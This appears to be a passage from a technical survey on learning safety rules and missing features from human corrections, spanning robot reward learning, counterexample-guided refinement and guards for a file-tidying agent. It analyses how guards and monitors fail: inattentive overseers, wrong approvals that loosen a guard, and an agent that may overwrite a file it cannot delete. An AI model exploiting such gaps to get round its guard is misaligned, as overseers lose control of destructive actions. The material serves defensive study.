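Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, so $\hat\beta$ is high. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower it gives a low $\hat\beta$, which suggests that the person was after something else. The robot then changes its weights by

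$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta-\alpha\,w\,\big(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big)$$

where $x_R$ is the planned path, $x_D$ is the path after the push, $\alpha$ is a step size and $w$ is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. At $w=1$ this is the ordinary update, and at $w=0$ the robot learns nothing from the push.

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm that held a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the method brought its paths significantly closer to the desired one than a fixed $\beta$ did, but the two methods did not differ significantly when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They didn't rate the robot as better at understanding the task, which makes sense because it can discount a push without identifying what the push was for.

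A low $\beta$ can have other causes. The robot did have a feature for distance from the table, but its ideal path dropped to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

A high $\beta$ can also mislead. In another test, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem because the more hypotheses a robot can express, the more likely a wrong one is to explain any single correction. If answers were perfectly consistent, a learner could rule out objectives until none remained, which would prove that something was missing, but pushes on a robot arm are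 far too noisy for that.

### Teaching a feature

Discounting a correction the robot can't explain prevents false learning, but the person will have to keep repeating the correction. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low $\beta$ prompts the robot to ask for *feature traces*, short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "too close to the laptop", the person moves the arm away from above the laptop several times, in different directions.

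A small neural network $\phi$ learns the feature from pairs of states along each trace, with the earlier state $s$ labelled as having more of the feature than the later state $s'$. It allows for shaky hands by treating each comparison as a matter of probability:

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the experiments, are enough to give 7,410 such pairs. Another 90 comparisons train the network to assign similar values to the starts of all traces, and similar values to their ends. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero and uses the push it couldn't explain to set the weight.

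In three tasks with a real robot arm, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve people then taught three features each in a simulator. Their features were somewhat worse than the researchers' own, but much closer to them in quality than to an untrained network's. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify and teach the feature behind their own corrections.

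Bobu and colleagues doubt that people could teach a feature as abstract as comfort, and they expect features with sharp boundaries to be cumbersome to teach. Many safety distinctions have sharp boundaries. For example, a contract either is or isn't the only copy, so a person can't trace a path along which that gradually changes. The network that learned the features also picked up accidental correlations when it received both positions and orientations as input, so the researchers gave it only the one they already knew was relevant.

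*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) isolates the missing feature by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the moved object can explain the correction. Other recent systems direct the person's attention to particular features. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names a feature it is unsure about before asking for demonstrations, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about features that earlier teaching neglected. Both help with features that the robot has but has learned poorly, but the robot can't name a feature it lacks.

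### Predicates from an explanation

People can often say what is wrong. *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that turns such remarks into predicates, starting with none. If the robot proposes to pick up a coaster and the user replies that it is too large to grasp, GPT-4 infers that a new predicate is needed, "object is small enough to be grasped", and that it must be true before any pick-up. The system then writes a Python function to test the predicate, and revises the function whenever its output contradicts something the user has said. Users also confirm which actions are feasible, so the system gets both positive and negative examples.

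Han and colleagues report that earlier methods for teaching a predicate by labelling examples needed at least 500 to 1,000 labels each. Their robot, using predicates learned from simple training tasks, solved 73 per cent of the hardest new tasks in simulation and 40 per cent in the real world.

*SkillWrapper* (2025) does something similar without a person, and is closer to CEGAR. It adds a predicate only when its current ones can't explain an outcome, such as when two stacking attempts both met the known preconditions but only one succeeded. It then shows both attempts to a pretrained model and asks for a predicate that separates them. This is the same kind of contradiction as the one at the start of this section, with success and failure in place of a person's verdicts.

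A user's sentence about one object can also apply to others. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) has a language model name a new feature and write code for it, then consider whether the user's intent covers more objects. Distance from a laptop can become distance from electronic devices, including phones and calculators. This broader feature saves corrections if the user was worried about spilling coffee on electronics, but not if the worry was only about unsaved work on the laptop.

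The new predicates still depend on what the system can measure. InterPreT's functions read the positions, sizes and types of detected objects, so they can easily express "too large" but not "too heavy". *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a user telling a robot to close its gripper slowly so that a baseball doesn't slip. A model would struggle to work out the need for slowness from images alone. The file agent can turn "keep it if it is the only copy" into a usable predicate only if it can search the legal department's archive.

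### Costs written from a takeover

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, combine a physical correction with an explanation. Their robots run on a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements, and the method leaves this model unchanged. When a robot is about to fail, a person takes control, fixes the problem and describes it, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The person also assigns the correction to a type, so the system can pool similar ones. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, picks out the relevant objects and writes a small program that scores their positions:

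$$C=C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\,C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant, such as while the robot is placing the mug, and 0 otherwise. The correction term penalises the fault, and the task term rewards progress. In later runs, if the gate is 1 and the correction term exceeds a threshold, the robot samples several movements, predicts where each would put the objects and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

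Because the vision-language model may have misunderstood the correction, the system checks each program against the recording. The first check requires the average score to be higher just before the takeover than during the person's correction and, where the recording continues, than after the robot resumes. The second requires the score to exceed the threshold at some point before the takeover. This second check is weak because the threshold is the lowest score from that same period while the gate is open, so a program is unlikely to fail it unless its gate never opens or its score never changes. A program that fails either check goes back for revision, but if it still fails when the revision budget runs out, the system uses the last version.

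The results are strong for so few corrections. With three to six per task, real robots completed an average of 61.0 per cent of their tasks' stages, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. In a simulated coffee-making task, eight corrections raised the success rate to 84 per cent. Retraining the movement model on human corrections instead gave a rate of 28 per cent, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this took the same number of corrections or three times as many.

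Bahety and colleagues also tested a program learned from one correction, "avoid colliding with the steam handle", in ten new scenes. It detected and prevented the collision every time, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. More importantly, the experimenters drove the robot towards the handle in every trial, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms. The two checks can't reveal them either, except in the short stretch after a takeover. Runs in which nobody had to intervene would be the natural test for false alarms, for the same reason that a guard should keep its confirmed decisions as well as its mistakes.

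Bahety and colleagues note that their programs, which use a geometric vocabulary, can't explicitly express contact forces or physical properties that the cameras don't show.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A system can also look for gaps before anyone objects. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, attached a monitor to a neural network that sorts images into known classes. The monitor reads the activity of one of the network's inner layers as a point $p$ with many coordinates. For each class it has stored clusters of points from training, each with a centre $c$ and a radius $r_i$ along every coordinate. The distance from a cluster is

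$$d(p)=\max_i \frac{|c_i-p_i|}{r_i}$$

If the point is a distance of more than 1 from every cluster of the predicted class, the monitor sends it to a person to label. If the label matches the network's prediction, the warning was a false alarm. After too many false alarms, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises its threshold. If the label is a class the network wasn't trained on, the system stores the example. Once it has enough examples, about 300 for handwritten digits, it retrains a copy of the network with the class added.

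The researchers started with networks that could recognise about half the classes in each of five image collections. With up to 3,000 questions, the system learned all five missing digits, and 81 per cent of its warnings were correct. On traffic signs, it ended up recognising 37 of the 43 types, but only 67 per cent of its warnings were correct, a lower share than with a simpler monitor based on the network's confidence. The retrained networks' accuracy varied a lot, from 97 per cent on digits to 54 per cent on small colour photographs, compared with 99 and 79 per cent for networks trained on everything from the start.

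Three thousand questions is a lot to ask of someone with other work to do, and Lukina and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and immediate. The method also finds only cases that look unusual to the network. The only copy of a contract looks the same as a contract with ten copies, so this kind of monitor would have no basis for flagging it. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) treats it as an inherent problem that monitors may miss anything outside their specification.

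### A missing symbol that no test detects

Sometimes a system appears to work even though its vocabulary is incomplete. CEDAR, which learns automata for Minecraft instructions, can use only the events it selects at the start, which form its *alphabet*. If it leaves out an event that the instruction needs, the automaton cannot represent that part of the instruction. Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR's selections with the alphabets of 44 automata they had validated and found an average accuracy of about 94 per cent.

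In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a task requires three cobblestones. Without a symbol for "has three cobblestones", the automaton may be unable to distinguish an agent with one stone from an agent with three. If the task then fails in the game, CEDAR can add the symbol and restart, keeping the earlier answers that still apply. But this requires a test that counts the stones. Suppose the instruction is "collect diamonds but sleep at night", the alphabet has no symbol for nightfall, and the test only checks for diamonds. The test passes once the agent collects its diamonds, so CEDAR doesn't detect that the requirement to sleep is missing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this failure but did not measure how often it happens.

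Tests may miss even faults that the alphabet can express. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults into correct automata, running the automata in the game exposed the fault 94 per cent of the time on average, but only 49 per cent for emerald ore, which is rare.

Human verdicts could reveal a missing symbol, but CEDAR's design makes this harder. CEDAR represents two runs that differ only in what the missing symbol would record as the same sequence of events. If a person accepts one run and rejects the other, either a symbol is missing or the person made a mistake. In the published pseudocode, however, CEDAR stores only one verified verdict per sequence, so the later verdict overwrites the earlier one. Storing both would preserve the contradiction with little overhead.

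### Splits that fit by accident

A larger vocabulary could supply the missing distinction, but it also increases the risk of a split that fits the examples by chance. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to repair a rule that predicts when a self-driving controller will stay in its lane. The rule could only combine comparisons such as "speed is greater than 0" with "and" and "or". For each wrong prediction, the method searches for the smallest change to the situation that makes the simulated outcome agree with the rule. It then gives the model both situations and requests a minimal edit to the rule. It rejects edits that contradict other rules or spoil correct ones.

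The original rule was wrong about 27 of 198 simulated runs. Eight language model versions, all since superseded, each produced a repaired rule that was wrong about none. But the researchers scored the repairs on the same 198 runs, so this shows only that the rules fit those runs. Experts then checked whether each condition in the repaired rules had any basis in the stated driving conditions and available data. For some models every condition did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a validity score of 0.2, meaning four of five conditions were invalid, although its explanation got full marks.

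A typical unjustified edit changed "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8" in a rule for declaring runs safe, and the arbitrary upper limit made the rule too cautious. In a rule for blocking actions, the same edit would let through every hazard with a value above 8.

The paper's example shows that a sensible procedure can produce a strange rule. Under the initial rule, a moving car is safe if the gap to the vehicle in front is *less* than 5.0. A run with a gap of 4.2 fails, a nearly identical run with a gap of 4.0 passes, and the repair lowers the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs but still requires the car to follow closely.

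The more irrelevant features a vocabulary contains, the more likely it is that one will separate safe files from unsafe ones by chance. In the earlier example, five of the six old project files were safe to delete and the sixth, a contract, was not. For a rough estimate, suppose each irrelevant yes-or-no feature is equally likely to be true or false of each file, independently of the others. The chance that a given feature separates the contract from the other five files is $2/2^6$, or 1 in 32. With 20 such features, the chance that at least one does so is 47 per cent. An inventory as large as CEDAR's, with 1,429 entries, would be expected to contain about 45. Bringing the expected number below 0.05 would require 16 reviewed files, and more if the guard could combine features.

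Asking about a copy of the contract with only the name changed would test more reliably whether the name matters. Everything else stays the same, including features that nobody thought to put in the vocabulary, whereas two existing files almost always differ in other ways.

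## What can still be guaranteed

In Clarke and colleagues' theorem, a "safe" result from CEGAR depends on an abstract model that contains everything the real system can do and a safety property that people wrote down beforehand. Replaying counterexamples exactly matters less for soundness, since mistaking a real violation for a spurious one only causes an unnecessary split.

A guard that learns from human verdicts lacks this protection. When a person wrongly overrides a block, the override both suggests that the cell is too coarse and supplies the label "allow" for part of it, so the error directly changes what the guard permits.

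The model and the property are also weaker. Few software agents come with a model of everything their actions could cause, so we can't be sure in advance that every unsafe case is blocked. The property exists only as a list of one person's verdicts, so the strongest possible guarantee is agreement with that person.

### Exact enforcement of a learned rule

One guarantee makes no assumptions about the person at all. When CEDAR combines the automaton $A_g$ for a Minecraft skill with the automaton $A_c$ for a rule such as "sleep at night", the result enforces both exactly. With $L(A)$ for the set of sequences that $A$ accepts,

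$$L(A_g\cap A_c)=L(A_g)\cap L(A_c)$$

This is true of every sequence, including untested ones. However, the combined automaton can be larger than the skill or the rule alone because it tracks the state of both. Combining a ten-state skill with the nine-state sleep rule could require up to 90 states.

The equation is exact only relative to the two learned automata, as Chen and colleagues point out. If the rule automaton has wrongly learned that a nap at noon counts as sleeping at night, the agent will follow that incorrect rule exactly. The equation still helps locate faults. If the combined automaton accepts a sequence that breaks the user's rule, the rule automaton must accept it too. The user can correct the rule, leave the skill unchanged, and combine the corrected rule with every other skill. All of this assumes the software records events correctly. For physical robots, Chen and colleagues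 also call for independently validated sensing and fail-safe control.

The file-tidying agent's guard can have a similar guarantee. A program can check that the guard's rules reproduce every recorded verdict, and it can reject any edit to the rules that changes one. This check is instant and conclusive, but it covers only the 12 deletions reviewed earlier.

### Random tests in place of a certificate

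Learning anything about unreviewed cases requires sampling them. Angluin, for example, replaces the equivalence query with a random sample of cases that an expert classifies. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) also avoids equivalence queries, because it doesn't assume that non-experts can judge whether a learned specification captures exactly what they meant.

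The earlier figure of 59 tests for an error rate of 5 per cent applied to a single rule tested once. In a refinement loop, each failed test leads to a new rule and another round of tests, and every round gives a bad rule another chance to pass by luck. Angluin's solution is to make the tests stricter each time. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable risk of ending up with a rule that is wrong about more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The first round may use up half of this risk, the second a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds $\delta$. A bad rule passes $q$ tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q\le e^{-\varepsilon q}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta/2^i$ gives the number of tests for round $i$:

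$$q_i=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first round requires 369 tests and the tenth requires 993. In the worst case, ten rounds would take 6,813 verdicts, or about 114 hours at a minute each.

Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, showed that the risk can shrink by less than half each round. If round $i$ gets the share $\delta/(i(i+1))$, the total is still at most $\delta$, but the number of tests in that round grows only with the logarithm of $i$. The tenth round then needs 770 tests, and the hundredth needs 1,222 instead of the 7,232 required by Angluin's scheme. Rounds two to four need slightly more tests than under Angluin's scheme, and only later rounds need fewer.

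The tests must come from the deployment distribution, the mix of cases the guard will face in use, because $\varepsilon$ is a share of that mix. A sample from last month's clean-up of build logs is weak evidence of how the guard will perform on next month's clean-up of the legal archive. The guard can also change the mix, since an agent that cannot delete a file may try to overwrite it instead.

Even with the right mix, the bound counts all errors equally. If one proposed deletion in 1,000 is dangerous, a guard that allows everything is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, well within the 1 per cent limit. That guard would pass the first round's 369 tests about 69 per cent of the time.

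Yarullin and Obiedkov ran into the same problem with a dataset of 101 animals. Their program learns which combinations of attributes fit the data and checks its theory against random ones. At least 99.5 per cent of these random combinations, such as an animal with both two legs and six, don't fit, so a theory that rules out nearly everything counts as nearly correct. In an experiment with only the yes-or-no attributes and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learned theories contained an average of 29.4 rules, compared with 58 in the complete theory. They still misjudged at most 0.3 per cent of combinations.

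To limit missed hazards, one can draw test cases only from those the guard allows and choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ for more dangerous actions. For example, reviewers would have to judge about 30,000 allowed deletions carefully and find none unsafe to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is unsafe.

### What silence is worth

Few people would review 30,000 cases, but an agent could easily perform that many actions while someone watches. Each run that passes without a correction is a weak test, because the person may have failed to notice a hazard. Let $h$ be the share of runs that contain a hazard, and $d$ the chance that the overseer notices the hazard and objects. Ignoring objections to harmless runs, a run passes in silence with probability $1-hd$. For $n$ independent runs,

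$$P(\text{silence})=(1-hd)^n\le e^{-nhd}$$

Since $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$, a hazard rate above $3/(nd)$ would produce complete silence less than 5 per cent of the time. After $n$ silent runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the hazard rate is therefore about

$$h\le\frac{3}{nd}$$

With 1,000 silent runs and an overseer who notices half of all hazards, the bound is 0.6 per cent. A perfect overseer would lower it to 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and an overseer who noticed hazards at that rate would raise the bound to 2.2 per cent. At the testers' refusal rate late in a session, about 5 per cent, the bound would be 6 per cent.

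The silence gives no information about $d$, because a safe agent and an inattentive overseer leave the same record. Someone therefore has to measure $d$ separately by planting hazards, as Anthropic did. If an overseer catches 50 of 100 planted hazards, $d$ is at least about 0.41 with 95 per cent confidence, and the bound after 1,000 silent runs rises from 0.6 to about 0.7 per cent. Both statements hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. The planted hazards must be as hard to spot as the real ones, since a command that wipes a disk is much easier to notice than the deletion of a contract's only copy.

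The runs also have to be independent. A thousand deletions in one folder on one afternoon may be a single decision repeated. If an overseer has watched only 30 independent sessions and $d$ is 0.5, the bound is 20 per cent. Whenever the guard unblocks a cell, the count for that cell restarts from zero, because the agent did not perform the actions in that cell while the silent record was building up.

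Repeating a check that finds no counterexample can give stronger evidence that none exists. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, tested this on CAPAL, the learning algorithm that CEDAR uses. CAPAL normally receives a counterexample from an oracle whenever its automaton is wrong. They made the oracle miss counterexamples up to 10 per cent of the time, and accuracy typically fell to between 80 and 95 per cent. They then had CAPAL ask up to four times and accept the automaton only if no check found a counterexample. This reduces a 10 per cent chance of a miss to 0.01 per cent, and accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent.

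Human overseers may start from a much worse position. If each reviewer misses 86.4 per cent of hazards, four independent reviewers will all miss a given hazard 56 per cent of the time. Reducing this to below 5 per cent would take 21 independent reviewers. One person reviewing 21 times would not achieve the same result, because those reviews would not be independent.

Missing answers do less harm when the learner knows that they are missing. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim studied a teacher who leaves a random subset of membership queries unanswered but answers equivalence queries. A learner can still efficiently identify formulas built from "and" and "or" without "not", provided the missing share stays below a constant. An agent cannot tell from silence alone whether its overseer approved an action or never saw it, so it doesn't know which answers are missing.

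### Blocking until someone approves

A guard can avoid relying on silence by blocking everything at first and allowing a new cell only after a person has approved something in it. This one-sided policy is meant to restore the over-approximation that CEGAR gets from its model. It isn't enough by itself, because one harmless file is little evidence that the rest of its cell is harmless. It does provide a guarantee if the rule has a suitable form, and one of Angluin's learning methods shows how.

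Take the six old project files again, described by three features: whether a file is a PDF, whether it belongs to Carla, and whether its name contains "signed". Suppose the rule for "safe to delete" is a list of conditions that a file must meet. The guard starts with all six possible conditions, including contradictory pairs such as "is a PDF" and "is not a PDF". No file can meet them all, so the guard blocks every deletion.

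Each time a person approves a file, the guard crosses out the conditions that the file fails. The build log is a text file of Ana's without "signed" in its name, so approving it leaves

$$\neg\text{PDF}\,\land\,\neg\text{Carla}\,\land\,\neg\text{signed}$$

The guard now allows the other four harmless files without further questions. The contract stays blocked because it fails all three remaining conditions, so the guard doesn't need to identify which feature makes it dangerous. Ben's invoice_scan.pdf also stays blocked unless someone approves it, which would remove the condition "is not a PDF".

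If the person's true rule is also a list of such conditions, every safe file meets all of them. A correct approval therefore never crosses out a true condition, and at every stage of learning

$$\{c : G(h(c))=\text{allow}\}\;\subseteq\;\{c : v(c)=\text{safe}\}$$

Equivalently, the blocked cases include all the unsafe ones. Wrong refusals can't make this false, because they leave conditions in place and only cause needless blocks. Angluin's more general version allows conditions with alternatives, such as "not signed, or not Carla's".

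One wrong approval breaks the guarantee. If someone mistakenly approves deleting the signed contract, the guard removes all three remaining conditions and allows every old project file to be deleted. The method has no step for restoring a condition, so a later objection can't repair the rule.

A correct approval can do the same damage if the vocabulary lacks the feature that made the action safe. Carla's signed PDF was safe to delete because the legal department had a copy, but approving that deletion also crosses out all three conditions. The guard will then let the agent delete a signed PDF that has no other copy.

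How long the guarantee lasts depends on how often approvals are wrong. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that if the error rate is much less than $1/m$, a sample of $m$ examples probably contains no errors, so a method designed for error-free data will still work. The earlier approval rates give a rough idea of whether a guard can rely on this. If one proposal in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 86.4 per cent of dangerous proposals and 97 per cent of safe ones, about 0.9 per cent of approvals are wrong, and the chance of at least one wrong approval in 100 is 59 per cent.

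Requiring three approved files before crossing out a condition would reduce the risk to at most 6 per cent, if mistakes are independent. LiSA's gate for broad rules relies on the same idea. But the extra approvals won't help if the person giving them wrongly believes that all signed files have backups, because they will make the same mistake all three times.

### When corrections are wrong

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of human corrections directly. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the data. The researchers trained an expert policy for each task so that they could estimate how many steps would remain to the goal after any action.

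Human corrections left the robot 3.16 times as far from the goal as the expert's action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

These figures measure speed, so a slow, careful correction would score badly even if it prevented an accident. People may also have chosen a different but workable method, such as grasping an object from the other side. Even so, the results are a reason to treat a takeover as some evidence that the robot was in trouble, but much weaker evidence that the person's replacement action was right. A guard requires only a judgment about whether the proposed action is acceptable, which is probably easier to get right than a replacement.

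The timing of the takeovers is more worrying for safety. People tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed, but the estimated value of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not they took over. If people watch software agents in the same way, they may not notice one that is making steady progress towards deleting the wrong folder.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' learning method treats corrections as hints, giving the robot a small bonus for steps taken under human control. It keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps just before a takeover, because that would reward the robot for getting into trouble. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus fades and the task's reward guides learning instead. On a two-armed task of putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, the method succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, while the best alternative never completed the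 task. The method can tolerate bad corrections because the reward for finishing the task provides an independent check, which a guard lacks if its only information about danger comes from the person.

CAPAL also tolerates wrong answers by relying on a second source. A language model answers its membership queries, and some of its errors are *persistent*, meaning that asking again doesn't help. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, it was wrong on several of them more than half the time over 30 attempts, so a majority vote on those numbers would be wrong too. CAPAL uses the same statistical comparison of histories as CEDAR to avoid relying on single answers.

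Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL recovers the correct automaton with high probability if the average error rate is below one half and the equivalence oracle is perfect. The proof relies mostly on the perfect oracle, which would have returned a counterexample if the final automaton were incorrect.

Their experiments with GPT-4o, since superseded, show how much the quality of the answers still matters:

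| How the model answered | Wrong answers | Learned exactly by standard L* | Learned exactly by CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| By writing a checking program once | 1.3% | 67.8% | 92.8% |

L* is Angluin's original algorithm for learning automata, and it assumes every answer is correct. CAPAL does better than L* in each row, but even with a perfect equivalence oracle it failed on most automata when 15.6 per cent of the answers were wrong. For a guard, the person would have to serve as that perfect oracle.

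The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) found that a version of L* with random tests filters out random errors well but structured ones poorly. A person's misconception about which files have backups causes structured errors. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys results for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the errors. A general method for finite sets of rules works in that case only if the error rate is at most roughly $\varepsilon$. So if a guard should be wrong in no more than 1 per cent of cases, the person's verdicts must be wrong no more than about 1 per cent of the time.

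Even that much error can make a correct rule fail the random tests described earlier. If the person misjudges 1 per cent of cases, a perfect rule will pass all 369 tests only about one time in 40. Jha and Seshia contrast formal synthesis with machine learning, which accepts noisy data and some misclassification. A loop driven by human verdicts has to accept them too, so it must allow a few disagreements per round. That requires either a looser bound or more tests.

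### Compared with a fixed rule

One reply is that a proof was never available. The realistic alternative to a guard that learns from corrections is a fixed rule that people already know to be wrong. In the AUTOSPEC study, the experts' original rules for household robots missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. Even SLAM's proofs depended on hand-written models of Windows that the loop did not check. An upper bound of 0.6 per cent with its assumptions stated is a clear improvement on these.

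The reply is convincing when the fixed rule is too permissive. A correction that only adds blocks may stop a safe action by mistake, which is merely inconvenient, but it can't create a missed hazard. Any earlier bound on missed hazards therefore remains valid without new tests, as long as the agent keeps proposing the same mix of actions.

The case for changing a fixed rule is weaker when the rule is too strict, because people can often work around needless blocks, whereas loosening the rule exposes them to hazards that earlier tests never covered. A designer could therefore apply new blocks immediately but delay each loosening until the person correcting the agent has reviewed a random sample of the cases it would newly allow. If that person judges 299 sampled cases correctly and finds no hazard, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the newly allowed cases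 are unsafe.

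## When refinement does not end

Reviewing 299 cases before each loosening is practical if the guard needs ten changes, but not if the changes never stop. CEGAR is guaranteed to stop only on finite systems. If a program's variables can grow without limit, a tool can keep splitting cells forever.

### One more constant every round

A program has two integer variables, $x$ and $y$, that both start at 0. The first loop adds 1 to each of them, any number of times. The second loop subtracts 1 from each until $x$ is 0, and the program then checks that $y$ is also 0. The check always succeeds because each loop changes both variables by the same amount.

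Suppose a tool starts with the predicates $x=0$ and $y=0$, which come from the program's text. After one pass through the first loop, the real program is in state (1,1), but the abstract model records only that neither variable is 0. That abstract state also includes (1,2), and one subtraction takes (1,2) to (0,1), so the checker reports a violation. Replaying the path in the real program leads from (1,1) back to (0,0), so the tool rejects the reported violation. A tool that takes its new predicates from the values along the path now adds $x=1$ and $y=1$, which separate (1,1) from (1,2).

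The next violation has two passes up and two down, because (2,2) still shares a cell with (2,3). The tool adds $x=2$ and $y=2$, then $x=3$ and $y=3$, and so on. After $k$ rounds it has excluded every false alarm in which the variables stay at or below $k$, but in the next one they reach $k+1$. The refinements are correct, but they bring the tool no closer to a proof.

The predicate $x=y$ is enough to complete the proof. It is true at the start, both loops preserve it, and together with $x=0$ it implies $y=0$. It divides the infinitely many states into two cells, and no transition leads from "equal" to "unequal".

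Jhala and McMillan, in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (2006), attribute such failures to a lack of generalisation. Their example program has one loop, which decrements $x$ and $y$ from starting values $i$ and $j$, and a check that applies only if $i=j$. Tools that compute predicates backward from the failed check produce predicates with the constants 0, 1, 2 and so on. Interpolation can do the same, since "$x=i-1$ and $y=j-1$" is a valid interpolant for a path with one pass through the loop.

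A tool can also get stuck on a variable that has nothing to do with the property. *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2002) gives a program in which $x$ counts upward forever in an early loop. The error lies behind two later tests, $y=25$ and $y\ne 25$, and no value of $y$ passes both. Refinement that works forward from the start generates $x=0$, $x=1$, $x=2$ and so on, and never reaches the tests. The paper's procedure works backward from the error and can skip such loops.

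*Refining Approximations in Software Predicate Abstraction* (2004) describes a different problem in SLAM. SLAM's theorem prover gave up some precision for speed, so the abstract model could still allow a path after SLAM had added the predicates that should have excluded it. The checker then returned the same path in two successive rounds. A repeated path is easy to detect, unlike an endless series of new ones. The refinement scheme in *Refining Existential Properties in Separation Logic Analyses* (2015) has a similar weakness. It prevents a counterexample from recurring only if a heuristic picks the right detail to track, and the scheme's developers doubt that the heuristic always does.

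The method can still be useful on infinite systems. Rümmer notes that a related algorithm also typically loses its convergence guarantee there, but tends to perform well.

### Widening the language only when stuck

A system that can't reach an error always has an adequate abstraction with two cells, but the boundary between them is hard to describe. One cell contains all the states the system can reach, and the other contains everything else. No transition leads out of the first cell and no error state lies inside it, so the check succeeds.

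Predicate abstraction needs an *inductive invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, is preserved by every step, and implies the property. According to Jhala and McMillan, it can succeed exactly when some combination of simple predicates, joined with "and", "or" and "not", is such an invariant. For the program above, $x=y$ is one. A program that sets every element of an array to 0 and then checks each element has no invariant of this kind, because describing the elements processed so far requires a "for all". A tool also cannot always determine whether a suitable invariant exists. Ball and colleagues point out that checking software properties is undecidable, so no refinement procedure can give an answer for every program.

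If a suitable invariant exists, a tool could find it by listing all possible predicates and adding them one at a time. Nobody does this, because the computation needed for the abstraction grows at least exponentially with the number of predicates. Jhala and McMillan also guarantee that the tool will find such an invariant, but with much less computation. They arrange the formulas in a chain of finite languages, $L_0\subseteq L_1\subseteq L_2\subseteq\dots$, in which $L_k$ might allow no constant larger than $k$. Starting with $L_0$, the tool searches the current language for an interpolant for each spurious path and adds the predicates it finds. It moves to the next language only if the current one contains no interpolant for that path.

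In the program with $x$ and $y$, $L_0$ doesn't contain the constant 1, so the tool can't record that both variables equal 1 after one pass. It has to describe the state another way, most naturally as $x=y$.

If some set of predicates is adequate, the procedure must stop with a proof. That set lies in some language $L_m$, so every spurious path has an interpolant in $L_m$ and the tool never moves beyond it. Every round either adds a predicate or moves to a larger language, and each language has finitely many predicates, so there can be only finitely many rounds.

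Jhala and McMillan tried this on 13 small C programs they had written to require non-trivial invariants. The model checker Blast verified eight of them with ordinary interpolation and 12 with the restricted languages. Two tools that compute predicates backward verified none. Verifying the remaining program required the constant 200, which does not become available until $L_{200}$, and Blast ran out of time long before that, despite the guarantee of eventual success.

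Later work tries to reduce the computation in other ways. In *Relaxed Stratification* (2015), Terauchi and Unno note that deciding whether a given language contains a suitable proof is very hard for many types of data, and they loosen the restriction to make the search easier. *Refining Trace Abstraction using Abstract Interpretation* (2017) takes the part of the program that a spurious path uses, including any loops, and computes a statement that stays true however often the loops repeat. If the statement is too weak, the tool returns to ordinary refinement.

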